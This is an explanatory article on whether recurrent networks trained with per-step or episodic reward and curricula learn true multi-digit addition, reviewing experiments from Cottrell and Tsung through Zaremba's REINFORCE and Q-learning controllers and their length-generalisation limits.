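# Learning multi-digit addition and other algorithmic tasks from episodic reward with recurrent networks: what success shows about learned algorithms

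## Addition as a step-by-step task for a network, and what "learning the algorithm" can mean

An algorithmic task has an exact rule that covers inputs of any length. Examples include adding two whole numbers, copying a string, and sorting a list. Neural networks are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure corrects little by little. Since the late 1980s, researchers have trained them on algorithmic tasks to find out whether they can learn the rule itself from a limited number of short examples. Addition suits this purpose because anyone can check an answer, the number of possible problems is unlimited, and the schoolbook procedure is short enough to write down completely.

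Much of this work used recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory from one item to the next. The training signal varied more, with some networks given the correct digit for every column and others given only a score. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*, trained standard recurrent networks to add using only one reward at the end of each attempt. Five of their 60 trained networks then added 2,000-digit numbers without an observed mistake. Whether those five "learned addition" depends on what the phrase means, which is easier to settle after going through the addition procedure.

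### Column addition as a two-state machine

To add two numbers in base B, a person works through the columns, starting with the lowest digits. Column t contains the digits aₜ and bₜ and receives the carry cₜ₋₁ from the column before, with c₀ = 0. In each column the person forms the total aₜ + bₜ + cₜ₋₁, writes down its remainder on division by B, and carries 1 if the total is B or more. Two digits of at most B − 1 and a carry of 1 make at most 2B − 1, so the carry never exceeds 1 and only one bit has to pass from each column to the next.

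Computer scientists call a device of this kind a finite-state transducer. It has a fixed number of states, reads symbols one by one and emits an output at each step. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) defines it with two tables. One gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol, and the other gives the output. For addition, the states are "carry 0" and "carry 1". Here is how the transducer adds 201 and 112 in base 3 to get 1020 (in decimal, 19 + 14 = 33).

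| Column, lowest first | State on entry | Digits read | Total | Digit written | State on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry 0 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 | carry 1 |
| 2 | carry 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 | carry 0 |
| 3 | carry 0 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 0 | carry 1 |
| end of input | carry 1 | none | 1 | 1 | stop |

The complete table for base 3 has 18 entries (two states times nine pairs of digits) plus two for the end of the input. The table for base 10 has 200 plus two. Sums of two-digit numbers use every entry, because any pair of digits can appear in the second column, with or without a carry from the first. They therefore include every step needed to add numbers with a million digits. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) uses symmetry to express the same fact, that enough digits to reveal the carry function are enough for numbers of any size.

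All this depends on the order in which the digits arrive. In base 3, 111 + 111 = 222 but 111 + 112 = 1000, so the highest digit of the answer can depend on the lowest column. A network that reads both numbers in full and then writes the sum from the highest digit down must store an amount of information that grows with the length of the numbers, which no fixed set of states can do for every length. Only the version that starts from the lowest digit, with the two numbers aligned, is a two-state problem, though the literature calls both versions "addition". *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) uses the two-state version for bases 2 and 4, with an end marker at which the network must output the last carry.

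In the experiments with reward, the network must move to the digits it reads. This trained network, the controller, acts on an interface, which is a fixed, untrained environment such as a grid of digits and an output tape. At each step the controller decides where to move, whether to write and what to write. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015) treats adding two digits as easy and locates the difficulty of multi-digit addition in coordinating that operation with the controller's movements and a record of the carry. A controller that sees one digit at a time needs more than two states because it must remember the upper digit while moving down to the lower one. In base 3, eight states are enough for numbers of any length: two for the carry on arrival at an upper digit, four for the possible sums of carry and upper digit (0 to 3), and two to hold the new carry on the way back up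 in the next column.

### How a recurrent network can hold the carry

At step t a simple recurrent network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input, and an output from the hidden state:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), yₜ = g(V hₜ).

Here xₜ is the input, hₜ is a list of numbers, f and g are fixed functions, and W, U, V and b are the weights. Because the weights are the same at every step, the network can accept a sequence of any length and could in principle add numbers of any length. If it handles each of the 20 situations in the base-3 table correctly once, and its hidden state afterwards is exactly one of the two that represent the carry, it will handle them correctly at every later step.

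One can build such an adder by hand. A single unit that outputs 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise will compute the base-3 carry cₜ if its input is aₜ + bₜ + cₜ₋₁ − 2.5. The digit to write is then aₜ + bₜ + cₜ₋₁ − 3cₜ. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) credits McCulloch and Kleene with proving, in the middle of the last century, that networks of on-off units can implement finite-state automata. A lemma in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows how to build such networks for automata that assign probabilities to strings, using one hidden unit for each combination of symbol and state. By that count the base-3 carry would take twenty units, which is more than it needs. Conversely, according to *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023), simple recurrent networks with on-off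 units can express only what deterministic automata of this probabilistic kind can.

Training sometimes produces a solution close to the hand-built one. *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained on binary addition that used only a few of its 20 recurrent units. One held the carry and another held the carry from the previous step, both of which the digit formula above also needs. A third acted as an exclusive-or gate, the non-linear part of adding bits.

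Trained networks generally use smooth units, so their hidden states are points in a continuous space. Each carry value, 0 or 1, corresponds to a region of that space, and the update has to pull the state back towards the region's centre at each step. Otherwise, small deviations can accumulate until, hundreds of columns later, the network confuses the two regions. A test on short sums would not reveal this. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) repeats the standard theoretical result that recurrent networks can simulate any procedure, with the important proviso "if properly wired".

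The LSTM (long short-term memory), the kind of recurrent network behind most of the results on addition, came out of a difficulty with the wiring. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the unit's response curve. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, review why this goes wrong. The slope of the usual S-shaped curve is at most 0.25, so along any path on which the weights stay below 4 in size the signal shrinks exponentially. At a factor of one half per step, about a millionth remains after 20 steps. Larger factors make the signal explode instead. Their remedy is a memory cell that adds to its content and never rescales it:

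sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ, output = oₜ · h(sₜ).

The old content enters with a weight of 1, so the error passes back through the cell undiminished. The input gate iₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and state, controls how much of the new content gₜ enters the cell. The output gate oₜ controls how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. Later versions multiply sₜ₋₁ by a third gate, so the cell can discard old content. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a related design with its own gates.

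Column addition with both digits in view doesn't need long memory, since the carry only has to survive one step. An LSTM helps when the relevant digit lies many steps back, either because the input arrives as one long string or because the controller has moved around the grid. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that finite-precision LSTMs can simulate counters, unlike simple recurrent networks and GRUs. This extra capacity can also be a drawback, because a network that can count its steps can unintentionally behave differently once the count gets high.

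### What the network learns from

In the second column of the worked example, the correct digit is 2. In supervised training, the network assigns a probability to each possible digit, and the training procedure raises the probability of 2 and lowers the others, as it does for the correct digit in every column. The training data include the answer digits but not the carries, so the network has to find an internal state that serves the same purpose as the carry. A stronger form of supervision also provides a trace, which records what a correct procedure read, wrote and moved at each step.

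A per-step reward gives the network less information. If the network writes 0 in that column, it immediately receives a low number, from which it can infer that 0 was a bad choice but not that 2 was the right one. Moves that write nothing may earn nothing, whether they were good or bad. With episodic reward, the network also loses the immediate feedback, because it makes all its moves and writes all its digits before receiving one number for the whole attempt. That number may reflect partial success, such as a point for each correct digit, but the network cannot tell from it which action earned what. Nachum and colleagues call this setting naturally harder for that reason.

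The difficulty grows very fast with length. Suppose that at each step a controller makes one of four moves and writes either nothing or one of three digits, which gives 16 possible actions. Its policy, the probabilities it assigns to each action given what it has seen, starts out roughly even. It will then produce a given sequence of two actions about once in 256 attempts, and a given sequence of twenty about once in 10²⁴. Several sequences may earn the reward, and partial credit helps, but a learner that begins with long sums will still have almost nothing to learn from.

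Training therefore often follows a curriculum, which starts with short inputs and lengthens them as the network succeeds. Curricula also help in supervised learning. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes decimal addition with an LSTM as a well-known task that requires a curriculum to be learned in reasonable time. A curriculum also complicates judging what a network has learned, because the longest input it saw in training depends on how far it progressed, and "longer than in training" has to mean longer than that input.

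### Experiments before 2015

The oldest experiment here, *Learning Simple Arithmetic Procedures* (Cottrell and Tsung, 1989), is close in design to the later ones. Rumelhart and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that a network could do symbolic work by writing down intermediate results and responding to what it had written, as people do when they note a carry above the next column. Cottrell and Tsung removed the written carry, so the input did not show whether the previous column had produced one. Their network, with 16 hidden units, saw one column of a base-4 sum at a time and chose among four actions: write a digit, announce a carry, shift to the next column, or stop. Training was supervised, with the correct action given at each step.

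Cottrell and Tsung trained a network on the 4,096 sums of up to three digits. When trained on a fixed random 1% of them, the network learned quickly but generalised poorly, and on a fixed 8% it got stuck. So they began with 1%, stopped before the network had fitted it too closely, doubled the set, and repeated this until they reached 8%. The resulting network did very well on the rest of the 4,096, but got 10% of 100 longer sums wrong. After brief further training on some of the longer sums, its error on others fell below 1%. Cottrell and Tsung concluded that it had clearly learned the task and needed only small refinements.

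The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The low error rate came after training on longer sums, so the only measure of generalisation from three digits upwards is the 10%. A network that implemented the carry machine exactly would also make no errors. Cottrell and Tsung's analysis of the hidden states is more persuasive. They projected the states onto the two directions in which they varied most. The first cleanly separated a shift that followed a carry from a shift that followed a written digit, which showed that the network represented the carry in an identifiable place. The second roughly tracked how far the calculation had progressed, which addition does not require. They found this interesting but did not investigate it further. It could be one source of the errors on longer sums, where elapsed time takes values the network has never met.

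Cottrell and Tsung also compared a Jordan network, which feeds its past outputs back to itself, with an Elman network, which feeds back its hidden state. Both learned the original procedure. When the order was changed so that the network had to shift to the next column before outputting the carry, the Jordan network failed, because the digits were out of view and its past outputs did not show whether they had produced a carry. The Elman network learned this version too, in about twice the time.

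In the "adding problem" from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, a network reads a long sequence of real numbers between −1 and 1, two of which are marked, and at the end outputs a scaled sum of those two. Unlike multi-digit addition, the task involves no digits and no carrying. An answer within 0.04 of the target counts as correct. After about 853,000 training sequences, the LSTM got about one in 2,560 test sequences wrong on sequences of at least 1,000 steps. This was strong evidence that an LSTM can retain information over long delays. As with episodic reward, the error signal came only at the end of the sequence, but it was supervised and gave the size and direction of the mistake. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also acknowledged that a cell built to accumulate may have an advantage on sums, so they added a multiplication version.

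Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained an LSTM with about 2.5 million weights to read short Python programs character by character and predict their output. They also used addition as a more familiar benchmark, with commands to print the sum of two numbers of equal length. Training on steadily longer numbers worked badly. Accuracy on nine-digit numbers reached 99% when they mixed examples from this schedule with examples of any length up to the maximum. They suspected that a network trained only on short sums uses its whole memory to store them, and must then reorganise that memory to fit another digit. This explanation fits the task, because the network had to store the numbers before it could write anything.

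The network scored 99% while receiving the correct earlier digits of each answer, even when it had predicted them wrongly. If the score counts single characters, as the quoted chance level of one in twelve implies, and errors fall independently, about one nine-digit sum in ten would still contain a mistake. Training and test sums also came from the same distribution. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged all this and pointed out that a network could do quite well by adding column by column without carries, or by memorising the two-digit sums. They did not know "how far the learned algorithm is from the actual, correct algorithm".

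Wrong rules can score even higher than that. In decimal addition, whether a column produces a carry depends on the columns to its right only when its own two digits sum to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits. A rule that checks only the two columns to the right of the current one, and assumes no carry if both sum to 9, gets about one digit in 200 wrong. It also gets 999,999 + 1 badly wrong. Nobody has shown that the 2014 network used such a rule, but 99% accuracy on random sums cannot rule it out.

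The Neural Turing Machine, from the same year, introduced the test that later work adopted, which was whether a system generalises well beyond its training range. Graves and colleagues took such generalisation to be the hallmark of a solution that works as a compact program. They connected a neural controller to a bank of memory locations that it could read, write and step through, and trained the whole system with supervision on tasks such as copying. An ordinary LSTM trained to copy sequences of up to 20 items was almost perfect up to that length but deteriorated rapidly beyond it, while the Neural Turing Machine could copy much longer sequences. The researchers then examined where it read and wrote, and summarised its behaviour in a few lines of pseudocode: store each item in the next location, return to the start, read the items back in order.

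Yet the same system, given 120 items, duplicated one of them and shifted everything after it out of place. When it had to produce several copies, it lost count beyond about ten. The pseudocode therefore describes what the network mostly did but doesn't guarantee it. The LSTM's failure at copying also says little about addition, because copying requires a memory that grows with the input and column addition does not.

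### Five claims that "it learned addition" may make

1. The network is correct on sums of the lengths it met in training.
2. It is correct on longer sums that somebody sampled and tried. This is what researchers usually mean by length generalisation.
3. It is correct on every valid input, of any length. Learning a rule in this sense is exact learning.
4. It reaches its answers by the intended procedure, at the intended cost in steps.
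5. Its competence carries over to tasks other than the one it trained on.

Fresh random sums of the trained lengths are enough to test the most modest claim, and *Learning to Execute* uses only these. Longer random sums are a stronger test, because a network that has memorised answers or tied its behaviour to fixed positions will usually fail on them. But they still miss rare cases. In decimal, a given run of ten columns will all sum to 9 about once in ten billion random draws, so a network that loses the carry on such runs can pass thousands of random tests. Sums constructed to contain these runs test the carry far more severely than extra length does.

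No finite set of tests covers every input. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) recall the philosopher Saul Kripke's invented operation "quus", which agrees with plus whenever both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A learner trained only on numbers below 57 has no evidence against quus. He and Wu prove when finite experience can rule out such alternatives. If what the learner reacts to includes a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count, then another learner exists that behaves identically on all the training inputs and differently on some longer one. If the learner reacts only to finitely many kinds of situation, then being correct on all inputs up to some finite size guarantees that it is correct on every input its memory can hold. The carry machine is of this second kind. A trained LSTM may not be, because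 it can count and its hidden state may track elapsed time, as Cottrell and Tsung's network did. He and Wu also note that a controller with enough spare states can imitate plus on short inputs and behave differently on longer ones.

So showing that a network adds correctly on every input requires a proof about that particular network. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) gave such a proof in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used a genetic algorithm to search for networks that were both small and accurate, and the adder they found was simple enough for them to prove it correct on all inputs. The best conventional recurrent network in their comparison reached about 79% on the same task. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* later stated that no network had demonstrably learned arithmetic in algorithmic form, which overlooks that result.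 It is harder to prove anything about ordinary networks, and Gold showed in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone.

Even correct answers on every input would not show which procedure the network uses. A controller that walked back to the lowest column before writing each new digit would still add correctly, but its number of moves would grow as the square of the input length. Similarly, linear and binary search find the same item in an ordered list of a thousand, but linear search can take up to a thousand comparisons and binary search only about ten. Fast and slow procedures earn the same reward for a correct output unless the reward also penalizes steps. Evidence about the procedure has to come from counting steps as inputs grow, from traces of what the controller read and wrote, or from its hidden states.

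Learning to add in one base is separate from transferring to other tasks. The machine for base 3 adds perfectly in that base, but it cannot add in base 4 because its table has no entry for the digit 3. Subtraction also needs just two states, "borrow" and "no borrow", but with a different table. A network that had become exactly the carry machine would need further training to do either task, and only an experiment can show whether it would learn them faster than an untrained network.

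## Two experiments of 2015: reward for moving, direct teaching for writing

Cottrell and Tsung trained their 1989 network by giving it the correct action at every step, including when to shift to the next column. Two experiments in 2015 used only reward to teach controllers where to move and whether to write, but still taught them which symbols to write by comparing their output with the correct answer. Wojciech Zaremba worked on both experiments, first with Ilya Sutskever at Google and then with three researchers at Facebook.

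Moving and writing are trained differently because backpropagation, the usual way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, requires an error that varies smoothly with the network's output. If the correct digit is 2, slightly raising the probability of writing it slightly lowers the error. A head's movement along a tape can't be adjusted this way, because the head either moves to the next cell or doesn't. The Neural Turing Machine avoided this problem by reading every memory cell at once in varying proportions, but it had to process the whole memory at every step. A head that visits one cell at a time needs much less computation, but its moves require a different kind of training.

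### Discrete heads trained by REINFORCE

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, gave a small LSTM three tapes, one each for input, memory and output. At each step the LSTM receives five cells around its position on the input tape, five around its position in memory, and its own previous actions. It then produces five outputs, which Zaremba and Sutskever trained with two different methods.

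| Output | Possible values | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Move on the input tape | back, stay, forward | REINFORCE |
| Move on the memory tape | back, stay, forward | REINFORCE |
| Whether to write a symbol now | yes, no | REINFORCE |
| Which symbol to write | a probability for each symbol | backpropagation |
| New content of the memory cell | a list of numbers | backpropagation |

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, works by trial and error. The controller draws its actions at random according to its policy, and training then makes the actions that led to more reward than expected more probable. For one attempt, the weights change in the direction

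Σₜ (Rₜ − bₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest. Rₜ is the total reward from step t onwards, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The baseline bₜ is a prediction of Rₜ. Subtracting it makes the update from a single attempt less noisy without changing the average update. Zaremba and Sutskever computed the baseline with a second LSTM, which read the entire input beforehand so that it could predict a low reward for a hard example.

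The reward for each written symbol was the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct symbol. This is zero for a confident correct answer and negative otherwise, so a controller could have avoided negative rewards by never writing. To prevent that, Zaremba and Sutskever forced it to write whenever the number of symbols still due equalled the number of steps left. On their longest reversals, with 15 symbols and 30 steps, this rule leaves so few spare steps that it nearly determines when writing begins.

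This signal carries far more information than episodic reward. After each symbol, the controller received feedback on how good its prediction was and, through backpropagation, on which symbol was correct.

### Five tasks solved, and three that were too hard

The tasks the system solved all consist of rearranging symbols. In DuplicatedInput, every symbol appears three times and the controller must write it once. In RepeatCopy, the controller must write two or three copies of the input. In ForwardReverse, it must write the input in reverse, but the input head can't go back, so it has to store the sequence in memory. Zaremba's doctoral thesis, *Learning Algorithms from Data* (2016), lists which of these tasks each version of the controller could learn.

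| Task | Plain LSTM | LSTM with direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | yes | yes |
| DuplicatedInput | yes | yes |
| Reverse | no | yes |
| ForwardReverse | no | yes |
| RepeatCopy | no | yes |

On the two tasks that the plain LSTM learned, the head only has to move forward and the controller writes the symbol it has just read. The other three tasks require moving backward or using the memory. Direct access adds the current input symbol to the output and to the memory, and the memory content to the output. The controller only sets the weight of each term, so it no longer has to learn to reproduce dozens of different symbols through its hidden state and mainly has to learn where to move. Zaremba and Sutskever considered it a drawback that this shortcut suits rearranging symbols and little else. It would be of little help with addition, where the digit to write usually differs from both digits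 in the column.

Even with this shortcut, the system needed a curriculum. About two thirds of the training examples were at or slightly above the current level of difficulty, a quarter came from anywhere up to that level, and the remaining tenth came from the full range. The level rose when the error per symbol fell below 20%, but at most once every 100 updates, because faster rises sometimes made learning collapse. The curriculum was much less effective without the examples from the full range. Without a curriculum, the controller could reverse or repeat only sequences of about five symbols.

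With all this in place, performance was perfect on inputs of up to 20 symbols for DuplicatedInput, 15 for the reversals and 10 for RepeatCopy. The controllers trained on these lengths, so the results support only the weakest of the five claims, correctness on familiar lengths. The results were also fragile. At least 80% of runs on ForwardReverse succeeded with the best settings, but finding those settings took a lot of work.

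The system could not learn to add long numbers, even in base 3, which Zaremba and Sutskever chose for simplicity. It also failed at RepeatCopy when the input head could only move forward. In that task the memory head moved at random, the controller never learned to use the memory, and training could not recover. The system did somewhat better at sorting, but it used what they called an ad hoc algorithm that made excessive use of the controller's internal memory. The controller, an LSTM, had 35 memory cells, enough to hold some information about a short list, so it could improve its score without learning to use the tape. Such a method runs out of memory as lists get longer. Later work on sorting gave the learner demonstrations or a guided search.

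Programming mistakes could explain such failures, and the first versions of the program did contain some. Zaremba and Sutskever devised a check that found them. On a tiny problem, they ran the network through every possible sequence of actions, weighted each sequence by its probability, and compared the resulting direction of change with the exact derivative. This check makes a simple error in the REINFORCE calculation unlikely, though they still thought a more careful implementation might solve the harder tasks. For the near future, they expected more from differentiable memory. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), which introduced a differentiable network for the same kind of task, concluded that models with discrete moves "do not learn well at present".

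### How the digits arrive

Whether a controller can "solve addition" depends heavily on how the digits are arranged in its input. If two ten-digit numbers are written one after the other on a single tape, the two digits of each column are ten cells apart. A head that travels back and forth between them makes about 200 moves, unless the controller first copies one number into memory. If the digits instead alternate on the tape, lowest column first, the two digits of each column are adjacent. A window of five cells then shows both at once, and the controller can add the numbers in a single pass while remembering one bit, the carry.

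Zaremba built the central chapter of his thesis on this idea. The LSTM from *Learning to Execute* had read each sum as one string of characters and never reached 100% accuracy, even on nine-digit numbers. He suspected that a lack of suitable tools limited the network more than a lack of capacity did, and compared it to a programmer who has to use assembly language for something that would be easy in Python. A better interface could help the network as Python helps the programmer.

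*Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, by Zaremba, Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Rob Fergus, uses an interface well suited to addition. The two decimal numbers are right-aligned on a grid, one above the other, and the reading head starts on the last digit of the upper number. At each step the controller reads one digit, moves the head up, down, left or right, and writes a digit or nothing.

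The other tasks were copying, reversal, adding three numbers, multiplying a long number by a single digit, and "walk", in which an arrow on the grid marks the direction the controller must turn before copying. As in the earlier system, the controller learned which symbols to write through backpropagation, which compared its choices with the correct symbols. The reward for moves was simpler, 1 for a correct symbol and 0 otherwise, and an attempt ended at the first wrong symbol.

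### Q-learning and its three changes

The Facebook team trained the moves with Q-learning. In this method the network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, namely the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. When an action leads to a new situation s′ and a reward R, training shifts the estimate towards

R + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

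where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The discount γ, a number up to 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The trained controller simply takes the action with the highest value. During training it took a random action 5% of the time, to explore.

Training the moves by Q-learning while teaching the symbols directly caused a problem. Early in training, a controller may read the right digits and still write a wrong one because its symbol output is untrained, so its correct moves receive no reward. Later, the same moves receive the full reward. Q-learning assumes that the value of an action in a given situation stays fixed, but here it kept changing. The team made three changes to the method, one to address this problem and two to address other weaknesses.

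The length-scaled discount deals with the fact that sums of different lengths look alike at the start. A correct first move is worth about 3 in a three-digit sum and about 100 in a hundred-digit one, and the first digit the controller reads gives no clue which it is facing. So the team divided each value by V(s), the number of symbols still to write:

Q̂(s, a) = R / V(s) + γ · (V(s′) / V(s)) · max Q̂(s′, a′).

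With four symbols left and γ = 1, writing the correct symbol contributes 1/4 and the next three contribute 3/4 if the controller continues correctly, for a total of 1. The total would be the same with four hundred symbols left. The count V(s) comes from the correct answer, so the team acknowledged it as "a form of supervision, albeit a weak one".

They handled the shifting values with Watkins's Q(λ), a 1989 version of Q-learning. The ordinary update uses one actual reward and the network's estimate of all later rewards. Here the rewards were exact, but the estimates went out of date as soon as the symbol output improved. With λ set to 1, the update adds up the actual rewards over many steps and uses an estimate only for the rewards after those steps. The sum has to stop at the first random action, which comes after about 20 steps on average.

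Finally, a penalty of κ · (Σₐ Q̂(s, a) − 1)² pushes the values of all actions in a situation towards a total of 1. The team reasoned that the correct action should have the value 1 and every other action 0. Without the penalty, an action that the controller rarely tries can keep a value that is too high, which may lead the controller to choose it on an unfamiliar input. The assumption isn't quite right for addition, where two different moves can both lead to the full reward, and the penalty then encourages the controller to commit to one of them. The team switched the penalty on only after the controller had become accurate on short inputs, because using it from the start hurt learning.

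### Success rates

For each setting, the team trained ten controllers, usually GRUs with 200 units, for about four hours each. The curriculum began with inputs of two or three digits and lengthened them each time the controller got everything right. A run counted as successful if the controller answered all 50 test problems of the given length correctly.

| Task | Plain, 600 units, 100 digits | Plain, 200 units, 100 digits | All changes, 200 units, 100 digits | All changes, 200 units, 1,000 digits |
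|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse, no recurrence | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Walk | 0% | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Walk, no recurrence | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, two numbers | 10% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, three numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, three numbers, extra curriculum | 0% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiplication by one digit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

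"No recurrence" means a feed-forward network, which has no hidden state to pass from one step to the next.

The changes helped on different tasks. The length-scaled discount alone raised success on multiplication from 0 to 100% at 100 digits. Success on reversal without recurrence stayed at 0% until the team added Watkins's method, which raised it to 100%. Neither change made a visible difference on two-number addition. Success was 70% with plain Q-learning and 60% with both changes, and only the penalty raised it to 100%. With ten runs per setting, the rise from 70 to 100% is weak evidence by itself, because if the two settings were equally good, all three failures would occur in the same setting about one time in five. The result at 1,000 digits is more convincing, because there the penalty raised success from 40 to 100%.

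No run succeeded at three-number addition without a special curriculum that began with sums that had no carries and many zeros. With this curriculum, plain Q-learning did as well as the improved version at 100 digits, but at 1,000 digits the penalty again helped, raising success from 10% to 60%.

For multiplication, every run succeeded at 100 digits and none at 1,000. The carry has two possible values in two-number addition, three in three-number addition, and nine in multiplication. The success rate at 1,000 digits falls in the same order, from 100% to 60% to 0%. A small drift in the hidden state at each step could explain this, since having more carry values to distinguish leaves less room for error. Three tasks with different curricula can't confirm that explanation, but they illustrate why perfect answers at 100 digits don't establish that a controller has learned the rule.

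The results for two-number addition are still far stronger than anything from *Learning to Execute*. The second of the five claims holds for all ten controllers: they were correct on sampled inputs longer than those in training. But the samples were random, so they contained few hard carries. Zaremba did not think the controllers had fully learned the rules. He said they coped with inputs about a hundred times longer than those in training and had trouble beyond that.

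Some side experiments measured how the reward affected learning. Binary addition has only four entries in its table of digit sums, but it took a median of 250 minutes of training, apparently the limit. Base 4 took 14.5 minutes and base 10 took 21.1. With only two digits, a guess is right half the time, so a controller that reads the wrong cells still gets plenty of reward. Larger bases make reward rarer but more reliable, and the team concluded that the gain in reliability outweighed the rarity.

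More detailed reward didn't help either. When the team replaced the 1 or 0 with the probability that the network had given to the correct symbol, addition slowed only slightly, from 21.1 to 24.2 minutes, but reversal went from 3.1 to 59.7 minutes and walk from 11.1 to 250. The team suspected that a reward that changes whenever the symbol output improves makes the values of moves even less stable. The REINFORCE system had used a similar reward, the logarithm of that probability, so it may have had the same problem, though nobody tested this directly. The published version of *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* reports that REINFORCE with the same architectural modifications could solve copying and reversal but was sensitive to its settings.

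### A reversal rule tied to the training length

None of the 80 GRU controllers that the team trained on reversal with Q-learning passed the test at 100 digits, while most of those it trained on two-number addition did. Yet reversal looks like one of the easiest tasks in the set. The controller needs only two states, one for moving right until it reaches the end marker "r" and one for moving left and writing each symbol it reads. The published version estimates that there are four candidate machines of that size, compared with 10²⁶² for addition.

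To find out why, the team ran separate experiments with LSTMs, GRUs and feed-forward networks, supplying the correct action at every step. The controller no longer had to search for moves, only to imitate them and learn which symbols to write. The feed-forward network generalised perfectly on copying, reversal and walk, up to 20,000 steps, but failed completely on the three arithmetic tasks because it could not store a carry. The recurrent controllers had the memory for arithmetic, but their success varied. On reversal, they could answer perfectly at the training lengths and then fail on longer sequences.

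The team looked inside controllers that had learned reversal from sequences of at most ten symbols, running them on a sequence at least twice as long. For each pair of steps i and j, they computed how similar the hidden states h were, relative to the average state E and the overall variance σ²:

Aᵢⱼ = ⟨hᵢ − E, hⱼ − E⟩ / σ².

A controller that follows the two-state rule should produce two solid blocks in this table, because all steps on the way out are alike and so are all steps on the way back. The feed-forward network produced these blocks. In an LSTM with 200 units the blocks were only loosely visible, and in one with 400 units the steps within each phase resembled one another even less. In the larger networks, the preference for moving left also changed during the journey, starting strong and then weakening. No outward journey in training had lasted more than ten steps, so the controller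 had learned to associate that many steps with a turn, and on a longer input it no longer strongly preferred either move.

The team illustrated the difference with two automata. The correct one stays in a single "right" state until it reads the marker, and has a single "left" state. The incorrect one has a chain of four "right" states, one for each step outwards, followed by a "left" state. The two machines behave identically on short inputs, but the chain has no state for a fifth step to the right. He and Wu's argument about learners that react to a count applies here.

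The correlations are the least conclusive part of this evidence. A hidden state with hundreds of numbers can vary from step to step in ways that never affect the moves, so blurred blocks don't prove that the controller was counting. The changing confidence is more closely related to the behaviour in question, and the failures on long inputs show that something depended on length. A poor search for moves can't have caused those failures, because they persisted when the team supplied the correct moves.

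A controller with 600 units also did worse on addition, where it reached 10% with plain Q-learning, compared with 70% for both 200 and 400 units. Dependence on length may be the reason here too, but the team didn't publish a similar analysis of the hidden states for addition. The larger network may instead be harder to train with the same method in the same time.

The team concluded from these experiments that the bottleneck was the controller, not Q-learning. This holds for very long inputs, where accuracy declined in much the same way whether the controllers had learned their moves from reward or from correct examples. But it doesn't hold for the whole process, because plain Q-learning failed on most tasks, and the controller never began to learn three-number addition without the special curriculum. The controller's limits became the main obstacle only after the team had made the search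 easy enough. The team suggested several possible remedies: adding noise to the hidden state, restricting it to discrete values, correcting its errors, or favouring controllers with a short description. Lan, Geyer and colleagues used the last of these approaches six years later for the adder that they could prove correct.

Removing the memory fixes reversal but makes addition impossible. The team had to choose a feed-forward network for tasks that need no memory and a GRU for those that do, and they were disappointed to find no single controller that learned everything. One reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the work in 2016, thought this raised doubts about the nature of the learned solutions. Another found the results "very anecdotal" and wanted to see consistent behaviour on perhaps 20 problems.

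### Three routes to the same sum

Among the controllers that learned addition, the team found three different paths of the head over the grid, all of which led to correct answers.

The grid allows such variety. A controller can read the upper digit of a column, move down to the lower digit, move left to the next column's lower digit, move up to its upper digit, and move left again. This path takes two moves per column, matching the team's count for addition. A controller that always returns to the upper row before starting a column needs three. Both are correct, since the order of the two digits in a column doesn't affect their sum.

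The winding path needs a slightly larger machine because the controller must track whether it is in the upper or lower row. In base 10, it needs four states for the start of a column (two rows times two carries) and 22 for the middle (two rows times the eleven possible sums of a carry and a digit). The total of 26 is close to the estimate of 30 in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*. So two controllers that both add perfectly may be different machines with different running times, and the fourth of the five claims, about procedure and running time, may hold for only one of them.

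Reward alone doesn't even guarantee that the controller reads the input. Zaremba pointed out that a search which can try many action sequences on the same problem and keep the best one could solve addition without moving over the grid at all, by finding actions that happen to produce the right digits. The controller can't do this because it must commit to each action before seeing its result and use the same policy on every new problem.

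### What the controller had to find for itself

In the grid experiment, the components of addition came from several places.

| Part of the task | Source |
|---|---|
| Which digits belong to the same column | the grid, which aligns the numbers |
| Starting with the lowest column | the head's starting position |
| Single-digit sums | comparison with the correct digit |
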